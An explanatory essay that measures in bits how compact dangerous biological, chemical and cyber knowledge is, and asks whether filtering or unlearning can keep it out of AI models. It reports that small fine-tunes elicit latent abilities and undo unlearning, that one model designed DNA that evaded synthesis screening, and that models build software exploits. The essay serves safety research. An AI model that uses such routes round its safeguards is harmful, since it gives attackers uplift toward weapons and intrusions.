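# How compact dangerous knowledge is, and whether it can be withheld from AI models

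## What does it mean to say that dangerous knowledge is compact?

Knowledge is compact when a short message is enough to pass it on to someone who already has everything else the task requires. A password is compact in this sense, but surgical skill isn't, because nobody can learn it from reading alone. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network can be of either kind, or a mixture, and this affects whether anyone can withhold it.

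Large language models have made this question practical. These are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can then answer questions, write software and advise on laboratory work. Much of what they learn is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A more thorough one would leave the model without the knowledge, either through data filtering (removing chosen material from the training data) or through unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge). How well either can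 work depends partly on how much knowledge has to be removed, so it helps to have a unit for measuring it.

### Bits, and who receives them

A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so picking one out of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of the teletype, whose 32-character alphabet needs five binary digits per character.

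A safe with a six-digit code has a million possible codes, so the right one amounts to about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). Knowing the code saves someone standing at the safe a search that would take 58 days on average, at one attempt every ten seconds. Each missing bit doubles the search, so someone who already knows the first three digits lacks only about 10 bits and can try every remaining code in under three hours. The code is useless to anyone who has no access to the safe or doesn't know which safe it opens.

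The amount of information in a message therefore depends on what its receiver already has. Information theory has a precise way to say this. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. The first million digits of pi would fill a thick book, but a very short program prints them, so their complexity is low. A million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the conditional version, K(x | y): the length of the shortest input from which a fixed general-purpose computer produces x when it also has y as auxiliary information. Put a piece of dangerous knowledge in the place of x, and everything the receiver already has in the place of y, and the result is

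K(hazard | background),

the description length of the hazard for that particular receiver. A compact hazard is one for which this number is small.

The information a person still lacks can be very small. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most one bit, however complicated the messages are. If an engineer owns two thick manuals, one correct and one with a fatal error, and can't tell them apart, she needs only one more bit to have a correct manual. More generally, if H is the average number of bits needed to remove someone's uncertainty, then H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X). That is, the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. So a task can require millions of bits overall, but only a handful more from someone who has already learned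 the rest.

No program can compute K for arbitrary objects, so the shortest description anyone has found gives only an upper limit. The value also shifts by a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. This constant hardly matters for a long file, but it could easily be much larger than a 20-bit secret. To get a usable number, one has to choose a particular receiver and measure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a quantity that counts the bits of predictive information a model absorbs from its training examples. The number of bits doesn't measure harm, however, since the combination to a safe and a losing lottery number can have the same length.

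### Fluency as the opposite case

A short message can't make someone fluent in a language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a best guess of 12.5 million bits for what an English-speaking adult has learned, with a plausible range from about 0.8 million to 41 million. The best guess is some 600,000 times the safe code, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 12 million of those bits, and grammar for only about 700. The figure for word meanings assumes 40,000 words, each placed in a "space" of 300 dimensions at one bit per dimension. These assumptions are rough, so only the figure's order of magnitude deserves much trust.

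Mollica and Piantadosi's low estimate for word meanings, about 554,000 bits, assumes that the learner already has all 40,000 concepts and only has to work out which word goes with which concept. They had innate concepts in mind, but an adult learning a second language is in a similar position. Already having the concepts cuts the information needed to learn the meanings by a factor of more than twenty, but what remains is still far more than anyone could pick up from a letter.

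Yet 1.5 megabytes is a small file that a computer can receive in under a second. Fluency is hard to pass on because people learn by exposure and practice, and some of what they learn is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. A count of bits is therefore a better guide to what a machine can receive than to what a person can.

### Three counts that are easily confused

When people disagree about whether some piece of knowledge is "only a few pages", they may have different quantities in mind. They could mean the number of bits it takes to write the knowledge down for a general reader, the number a given person lacks, or the number a given model lacks.

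A chapter in an advanced textbook is the same length for everybody, but readers differ in how much of it they lack. A specialist who teaches the subject lacks almost none of it, while a beginner lacks the chapter and the courses that lead up to it, which is much more than the chapter alone. A model that learned from the book may lack very little. By contrast, the burglar lacks all 20 bits of the safe code, and so does any model trained on public text, because wide reading does not help with a number that somebody chose at random.

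The risk of misuse depends on whether a model knows what its user needs but doesn't know. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. A model gives a great deal of uplift if it supplies necessary knowledge that the user could not get another way, but none if it only repeats what the user already knows or would have quickly found in a library.

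The model's gap is also the hardest of these quantities to observe. Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has but does not show, from teaching, which gives it a new one. Two models can perform equally badly on a test although the ability is latent in one and absent from the other, so a failed test alone does not show whether a model is a few bits short or a few million. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with a little further training, whereas teaching an absent one is harder, and the difficulty is more predictable.

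### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its parameters (also called weights) are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The model acquires its knowledge through training, which sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining runs that use billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of data, for example to make it better at reading X-ray images or to make it decline certain requests.

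This way of learning makes facts hard to remove. A single fact in a model can depend on many parameters that also serve other facts, whereas the owner of a database can delete the row that holds a fact. A model can also get information without training, and so without any change to its parameters, when a user pastes a document into the conversation or the model searches the web.

Who holds a model's parameters matters as much as what they contain. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the advanced models people call "open source" are really open-weight, because their developers keep back the training data and the training process. A developer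 can publish a closed model later, but it cannot take back a published one. Some misusers need no technical skill, because one capable team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered copy for others to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

Publishing a model therefore makes its refusals less important and the contents of its parameters more important. Tse and colleagues argue that nobody who obtains a model can reactivate a capability it never learned. That seems right, though a user can still try to teach the model the capability from scratch, or supply the missing information when using it.

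### Why researchers test with stand-ins

To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, researchers have to ask it questions, but publishing a list of dangerous questions and answers would spread that knowledge. They therefore use a proxy, a harmless subject or test that stands in for a dangerous one.

The main proxy for hazardous knowledge in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Li, Pan and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000 and describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Specialists in biology, cyber and chemistry sketched how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the hazardous knowledge but not part of it. Some questions concern a precursor, such as published research that a harmful project would have to build on. Others concern a neighbouring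 topic just short of the sensitive one, or a single component of something that is dangerous only as a whole. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive content. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cyber and 408 in chemistry.

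A WMDP score is more informative when it is low. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, whereas a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more hazardous facts, but it isn't evidence about laboratory work, because the withheld questions were also multiple-choice.

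A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore kept a subset of 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone, and made a second version, of 1,076 questions, that scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare them. Scores on the original multiple-choice test deserve some suspicion, especially when they are only moderately above chance.

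### The dilemma

If a dangerous piece of knowledge is compact and only a few documents contain it, a developer can find those documents and leave them out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked in their experiments with proxy biology, since scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data. Filtering has done much less against toxic language or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, which are tendencies that need no precise knowledge. A broad skill such as programming is not a tendency in their sense, but it is also hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from a vast number of ordinary documents.

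Knowledge compact enough to filter cleanly out of a model's training data is also easy to supply later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper along with each question, the models answered well, even though they had not learned the material in training. People can pass on a short secret just as easily, which makes it an information hazard. Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2011 for a risk that arises from spreading true information, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards*.

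No one can leak a diffuse skill, such as finding faults in software, in a single message, but no one can identify the documents that hold it either, and trying to remove it from a model damages related knowledge. Li and colleagues saw this damage even with a fairly narrow target. Their unlearning method cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the virology and computer security scores within that broad test fell sharply, and doctors and network defenders need those subjects. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

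Diffuseness also offers protection mainly when the knowledge is held by people. A model the size of those O'Brien and colleagues trained has 6.9 billion parameters. At the common 16 bits each, they fit in a file of about 14 gigabytes, which is an ordinary download. Anyone who publishes that file releases all the model's skills at once, including skills that no human teacher could explain in a letter.

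## How can the information in a capability be counted in bits?

Training a model on a task can give an idea of how many bits it lacks, which a failed test doesn't show. If the model does well after training on very little data, it probably lacked little information. To turn this into a number, researchers use the fact that a model's prediction error is also the length of a message.

### Why a prediction error is a length

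A language model gives every possible answer a probability. Its loss on a question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If p is one half, the loss is 1 bit. If p is 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, and if the model is certain of the correct answer, the loss is zero. (Papers often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

A sender and a receiver who both have this model can agree in advance on a code with short codewords for the answers that the model rates as likely and longer ones for the rest. An answer with a probability of 1/16 gets four binary digits, as it would if it were one of 16 equally likely answers. So the loss is the number of digits needed to send the correct answer to someone who already has the model. Real probabilities rarely give a whole number of digits, but arithmetic coding can pack a long series of answers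 into one message that is at most about two bits longer than the sum of the losses.

### Sending a trained model by sending the answers

Donoway and colleagues build their measure on a method called prequential ("predictive sequential") coding, which they explain with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model on n examples, each consisting of an input, such as a question, and its correct answer, called the label. She wants Bob to have the same trained model. Bob has the starting model and the n inputs, but not the labels.

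Alice could send him the trained parameters, but that might take billions of bits. Instead, the two agree on an exact training procedure, down to the random seed, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice encodes the first label, using the code that the starting model's predictions define, and sends it.
2. Bob's copy makes the same predictions, so he can decode the label.
3. Both of them train their copies on that example. They follow the same procedure, so the copies stay identical.
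4. They move on to the next label and use the updated model to encode it. The model has usually improved, so the label usually costs fewer bits.

After receiving the last label, Bob can go over the same examples as many more times as Alice did, without Alice sending anything else. The length of her whole message is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trains on that example. If the losses were measured after training, the model could have memorised the examples, and its loss on them would be a poor measure of what it had to learn.

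### What the model absorbed

Some of what Alice sends is of no lasting use. Even the finished model can't predict every label perfectly, perhaps because two answers are equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary. Its average loss on fresh examples, the test loss L, shows how many bits per label remain unpredictable. Subtracting that amount for each of the n labels leaves the excess description length (EDL):

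EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before any training, ℓ₂ the loss on the second label after training on the first, and so on. EDL is an estimate of how much the model took from the examples that also helps it with new ones.

Here are two imaginary models, each trained on eight labels and each with a final test loss of 1 bit:

| | Loss on each label (bits) | Total | EDL (total − 8 × 1) |
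|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Model B | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 3 |

Both models start with a loss of 4 bits and end with a loss of 1, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them. But model B made its whole improvement after one example, which suggests elicitation. The ability was probably there already, and the example only indicated which ability the task required. Model A needed three examples to improve as much, which looks more like teaching. No threshold separates elicitation from teaching, and eight labels are too few to support a strong conclusion.

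A better sign is how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. The loss on the next label can serve as a rough test loss at each point. After one example, model B has absorbed 4 − 1 = 3 bits. After two, the total is still 3 bits, or 1.5 per example, and after eight the average is down to 0.375. Model A has absorbed 1 bit after one example, 3 bits after two and 6 bits after three, so its average rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2 before it falls. Donoway and colleagues predict that, in general, EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, whereas in teaching it may rise first.

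The rise in EDL per example comes from tasks with many parts. Suppose a task requires K separate concepts and each example shows one of them at random. While the model has yet to see most of the concepts, it does badly on new examples, however well it has learned the few it has seen, so little of the information in its training examples counts as absorbed. As it sees more concepts, its test loss falls and more of the information from earlier examples counts. In this simplified setting, EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at around 179 examples, though it takes 519 on average to see every concept at least once.

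### Why the number belongs to a model and a method

EDL depends on the receiver, as the conditional description length K(hazard | background) does. If model A had started with a loss of 1 bit on the first label, it would have had nothing to learn from the same eight examples, and their EDL would have been zero.

EDL also depends on the training method. If model A had reached the same final test loss through a more cautious procedure, with losses of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total would have been 20 bits and the EDL 12 bits, twice the earlier EDL for the same model and task. Donoway and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. But two EDL figures are comparable only if they come from the same method. EDL is also an unreliable safety margin, because someone with a better method might need fewer bits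 than the developer measured.

### Three simple cases

Donoway and colleagues also work through several toy models, which show what EDL does and doesn't count.

In one of them, each label is picked at random from k equally likely answers, regardless of the input, so it takes log₂ k bits to send. Fresh labels take just as many bits to send with the finished model, so EDL is zero on average, even if the model has memorised every label in its training data. By the same logic, if a model had memorised a hundred safe codes, they would not count towards its EDL on a test about other safes.

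In another case, a single example settles which rule applies. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input. The learner therefore gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If "yes" is correct, that answer takes 3 bits to encode and leaves only one possible rule. A yes-or-no answer can therefore carry more than one bit if it is surprising enough. Donoway and colleagues also describe an answer that removes more bits of uncertainty about the rule than it takes to encode, but the two conditions they set for this case can both hold only when the two amounts are equal. Such an example is valuable because the learner needs those 3 bits only once and can then use the rule on every later question. The same may be true of a pretrained model when it can respond in several ways and the prompt doesn't make clear which one the user wants.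 Asked what 2 + 2 is, it could say "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of response is wanted.

The last case is a required format, such as beginning every answer with "The answer is". A model learns the phrase within a few examples, and its loss drops quickly even though it has learned nothing about the subject. This early drop can make teaching look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the actual answer.

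### What experiments have found

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion paper, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching the model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

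The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. In a preview, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two different models, which could differ in many other ways. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

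If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a model whose safeguard only hides an ability needs just a few bits of information to show it. That is one reason to expect models to relearn quickly after unlearning, and to expect data filtering to be harder to reverse.

Another way to limit information is to cap how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of a model with billions.

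Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went lower still in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fixed the roughly 7.6 billion parameters of a version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added an adjustment controlled by 13 trained numbers. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 trained numbers, it reached 95%.

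Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each make 208 bits, or 26 bytes. For a receiver who already has the model and the method, the description length of this improvement is therefore at most about 208 bits. This is roughly ten times as long as the six-digit safe code, and far too little to hold a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the knowledge, and that the thirteen numbers may only have changed the style of its output, for example by making its answers longer.

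They got this result with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and receives a mark. A mark of right or wrong supplies at most one bit per attempt. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, brought the score to only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Their explanation is that worked solutions also contain a lot of wording irrelevant to getting the answer right, which a model learning to imitate them has to store too.

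Much of the jump from 76% to 91% may have come from matching the format of the test, because the same model scored 88.2% before any training in a second set-up. Harder tests are more informative. Across six maths tests in the second set-up, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%. The 13 numbers therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

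The number of trained parameters needed also depended on the starting model. Llama models, from Meta, typically needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. That would weaken the result as evidence about reasoning, but it fits the idea that small updates bring out what the model has already learned. All of these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to other fields.

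These findings suggest a test for abilities that a model has but doesn't show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on a suspected behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its parameters change, then comparing the result with that of training all of them. The hypothesis is that limited training will come closer to matching full training in a model that already has the behaviour than in similar models that lack it. The test therefore needs control models without the behaviour, which for dangerous knowledge would mean a comparable model that never learned it.

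### How much a model can hold

EDL leaves out stored facts that don't help a model with new questions. Other researchers have tried to measure how much a model can store in total.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic facts, such as details of invented people, and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

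*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any reduction in code length had to come from memorization. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 25 billion bits, or a little over 3 gigabytes. That is an extrapolation, because the largest model with a listed capacity on random strings had only about 7 million parameters, a thousand times fewer. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average amount memorized only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

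Both figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures only about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own small models, again on random data. The amount stored also depends on repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) points out.

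Basareh and colleagues think earlier work underestimates capacity because its models were trained too briefly and with poorly tuned settings. They showed very small models each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each item inside the model). Their largest set had 49,920 facts, so the trend may not continue in large models. The table that holds a list of numbers for each item also grew with the number of facts, and could have stored some of the information.

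The disagreement makes little difference to withholding knowledge. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 5.5 billion bits. The 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for fluent English would take up less than 0.25% of that. Any compact hazard would fit, so a developer can't count on ordinary knowledge crowding it out. The need for repetition might help a little, since a model may not retain a fact that appears in only a few documents.

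The storage figures also give a rough check on the difference between teaching and elicitation. Donoway and colleagues report that training only a few parameters starts to perform worse than full fine-tuning when a task requires more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. The teaching threshold is close to the measured storage capacity, which makes sense if teaching fills the parameters with new material. Why the elicitation threshold is so much lower is still an open question.

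### What the count misses

EDL is an average over a task, so it can badly undervalue a single decisive fact. Suppose a fact saves a model 10 bits on one question in a thousand and nothing on the others. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits per question, even if a project can't succeed without it. A model could also learn thousands of bits about the other 999 questions and still be unable to help with the project. An evaluator can test the decisive step separately, but first has to know which step it is.

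The estimate is also least certain when there are few examples. It depends on which examples the researcher happened to draw and on their order, and its relative error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Elicitation often needs just a handful of examples, so the estimate is noisiest in the cases that matter most for safety. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, which produced the 13-parameter result.

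No public study appears to have measured these bits for a real weapons capability. The published experiments all use harmless tasks. To measure EDL for a dangerous task, researchers would have to train a model on the correct answers, which would make the model more hazardous. They could use a proxy such as WMDP instead, but that would measure only the bits a model needs to answer the proxy's questions, and nobody knows how closely that number tracks the bits it would need to help with a weapon.

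## How does compactness differ between biology, chemistry and cyber?

Without bit counts for real weapons, we have to compare the three domains using simpler questions: what the written part of the hazard consists of, how much of it is already public, what else an attacker needs, and whether defenders can cancel the hazard once they know about it.

Description length covers only information, so what else an attacker needs also matters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an attacker on a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. A model can add rungs that consist of information or computer work, but it can't add laboratory supplies or centrifuges.

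### A genome is a short file

A genome is an organism's complete genetic text, written in four chemical letters. Specifying one of four letters takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The virus phiX174, which infects bacteria and is harmless to people, has a genome of 5,386 letters, enough to fill about two printed pages. The genome therefore takes at most 10,772 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes. That is about 540 times as much as the six-digit safe code, but less than a thousandth of the estimate for fluent English.

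The file can be this short because a living cell provides everything else, including the machinery that copies DNA and builds proteins. In K(hazard | background), the background includes a working cell. A person who has only the file, two pages of letters, still needs physical DNA and cells that will act on it.

A gap in knowledge can amount to only a few bits and still take a lot of work to close. CSIS describes a recent experiment in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to write thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had nearly 300 chemically synthesised, and 16 produced viable viruses. Picking out a working genome from those 300 takes only about 4 bits (log₂(300/16) ≈ 4.2), but nobody had those bits until the laboratory tests were done. The project also needed expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and a round of filtering by computer.

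The step from file to molecule can also be safeguarded by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US health department issued a screening framework in 2023, but CSIS notes that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Screening is also imperfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which the model designed DNA that got past at least one screening method for 7 of 10 targets, though Anthropic is not confident that differences between models on this test would carry over to real orders.

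### The rest of the written part

Biologists' papers, methods and troubleshooting advice take up far more space than sequences, and models have already learned much of this material. On a virology test with questions about images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and the previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.47, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.221. The test measures answers to questions, though, not laboratory work. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

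Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and they involve different kinds of knowledge. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past the first threshold, as a precaution, but not the second. The knowledge behind a known weapon exists in writing somewhere, so an AI developer can at least try to find it and filter it out of the training data. That isn't possible for a weapon nobody has designed yet, because no document describes it.

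Current models seem to lack the judgement needed for the second threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an account of an exercise in which Anthropic gave teams 16 hours and its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to work on a research problem. In one of the two scenarios, which concerned viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overrated small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

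Short tests can hide this weakness. Opus 5 roughly matched an earlier model, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but did much worse on a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run with an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. These three runs are a very small sample, but they suggest that answering questions well and completing a long project are separate abilities, and that the second is hard to write down.

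Defenders can't neutralize a biological hazard quickly. A vaccine takes months at best to develop and manufacture, and then people have to be vaccinated. CSIS recommends investing in surveillance and in vaccines that can be adapted quickly, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

### A list of molecules

Chemical structures are even shorter than genomes, since a chemist can write most small molecules on a single line. In a 2022 commentary on a drug discovery model, Fabio Urbina and colleagues concluded that its beneficial and harmful uses were very close together. According to *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the model generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. It is hard to see how a developer could have separated the two uses, because anyone who designs medicines has to know what makes a molecule poisonous.

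The main objection is that a list of molecules doesn't include instructions for making them. Their toxicity was only predicted by a computer, and the roughly 15 bits needed to identify one of them (log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.3) don't establish whether anyone could make it. An attacker would also need ingredients, equipment and the skill to do the work without being poisoned. Someone with none of these gains little from a new structure, since the open literature already describes many toxic chemicals. A well-equipped laboratory needs the least help, but it would get more use from the list.

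This objection is convincing for a model that produces only structures, but weaker for today's general-purpose models, which can also discuss how to make things. CSIS writes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that such models had passed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests and did better than experts on some troubleshooting tasks.

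There is little public evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming (having people play attackers) for them on Opus 5. It relies on monitoring and on automatic filters that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use. Using these filters implies that Anthropic thinks some chemical weapons knowledge can be separated from ordinary chemistry, but it doesn't show how much.

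Experts worry more about biology than chemistry. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The group's top concern was biology that could start a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks. This ranking probably reflects the scale of the damage more than how compact the knowledge is. A pathogen can spread by itself, whereas a chemical attack is limited by how much someone makes and releases. Defenders can't change what a toxic chemical does to the body, so they depend on controlling ingredients, detecting releases and protecting or treating people.

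### A single software flaw

In cyber, the most compact hazard is a vulnerability, a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Pointing to one line in a program of a million lines takes about 20 bits, the same as the code to the safe. Describing the mistake in a sentence or two might add a few hundred bits. That can be enough for a reader who already has the program and knows how to attack it.

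Until someone finds a software flaw, no document describes it, so there is nothing to filter from a model's training data. But the software's code is often public, and a sufficiently skilled person or model can work out the missing information from it, which nobody can do with a randomly chosen combination for a safe.

A vulnerability, unlike a genome, also becomes useless to an attacker on any machine that has installed the developer's patch. Researchers can therefore publish real flaws as test material. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two such collections. ExploitBench has 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and ExploitGym has 898 across a range of widely used software. By contrast, the WMDP team kept its most sensitive biology questions private, because no patch can make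 the underlying facts useless to an attacker.

A short patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it yet. ExploitBench gives a model the faulty version of a program and the patch, and the model has to build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. No other model did this with any of the flaws in the standard set-up, and the best result among them in a custom set-up was 2.

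The speed of patching therefore matters more as models improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some of them access to Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that the main national security risk is defenders failing to keep up with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. Some flaws, including the weaknesses that AI has found in cryptographic schemes, also take much longer to fix than flaws in a browser.

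### Skill at finding and exploiting flaws

To find vulnerabilities, someone has to read code, work out what it will do with unexpected input and notice where that differs from what its author wanted. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may be planning either to repair it or to break into a system that runs it.

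Developers' statements from 2026 suggest that models can acquire cyber skill without special training. In June, Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill in its mid-sized model Claude Sonnet 5 probably came from the model's general capabilities. In July, it said it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. By contrast, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February, was the first model it had trained specifically to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*.

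Opus 5 is the more informative case, because Anthropic published separate results for finding flaws and for exploiting them. It switched off the models' safeguards for these tests:

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
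| Firefox attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. The two models perform about equally on many tests outside cyber, so exploitation may depend on something more specialised than general ability. But exploitation clearly improves with general ability too, since Opus 5 produced full Firefox exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8.

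"Not deliberately trained" also doesn't mean that the model learned the skill without security material, since pretraining data normally contains a lot of writing about security. Anthropic says only that the skill "likely" came from general improvements. Settling the question would require training two otherwise identical models, one with security material and one without.

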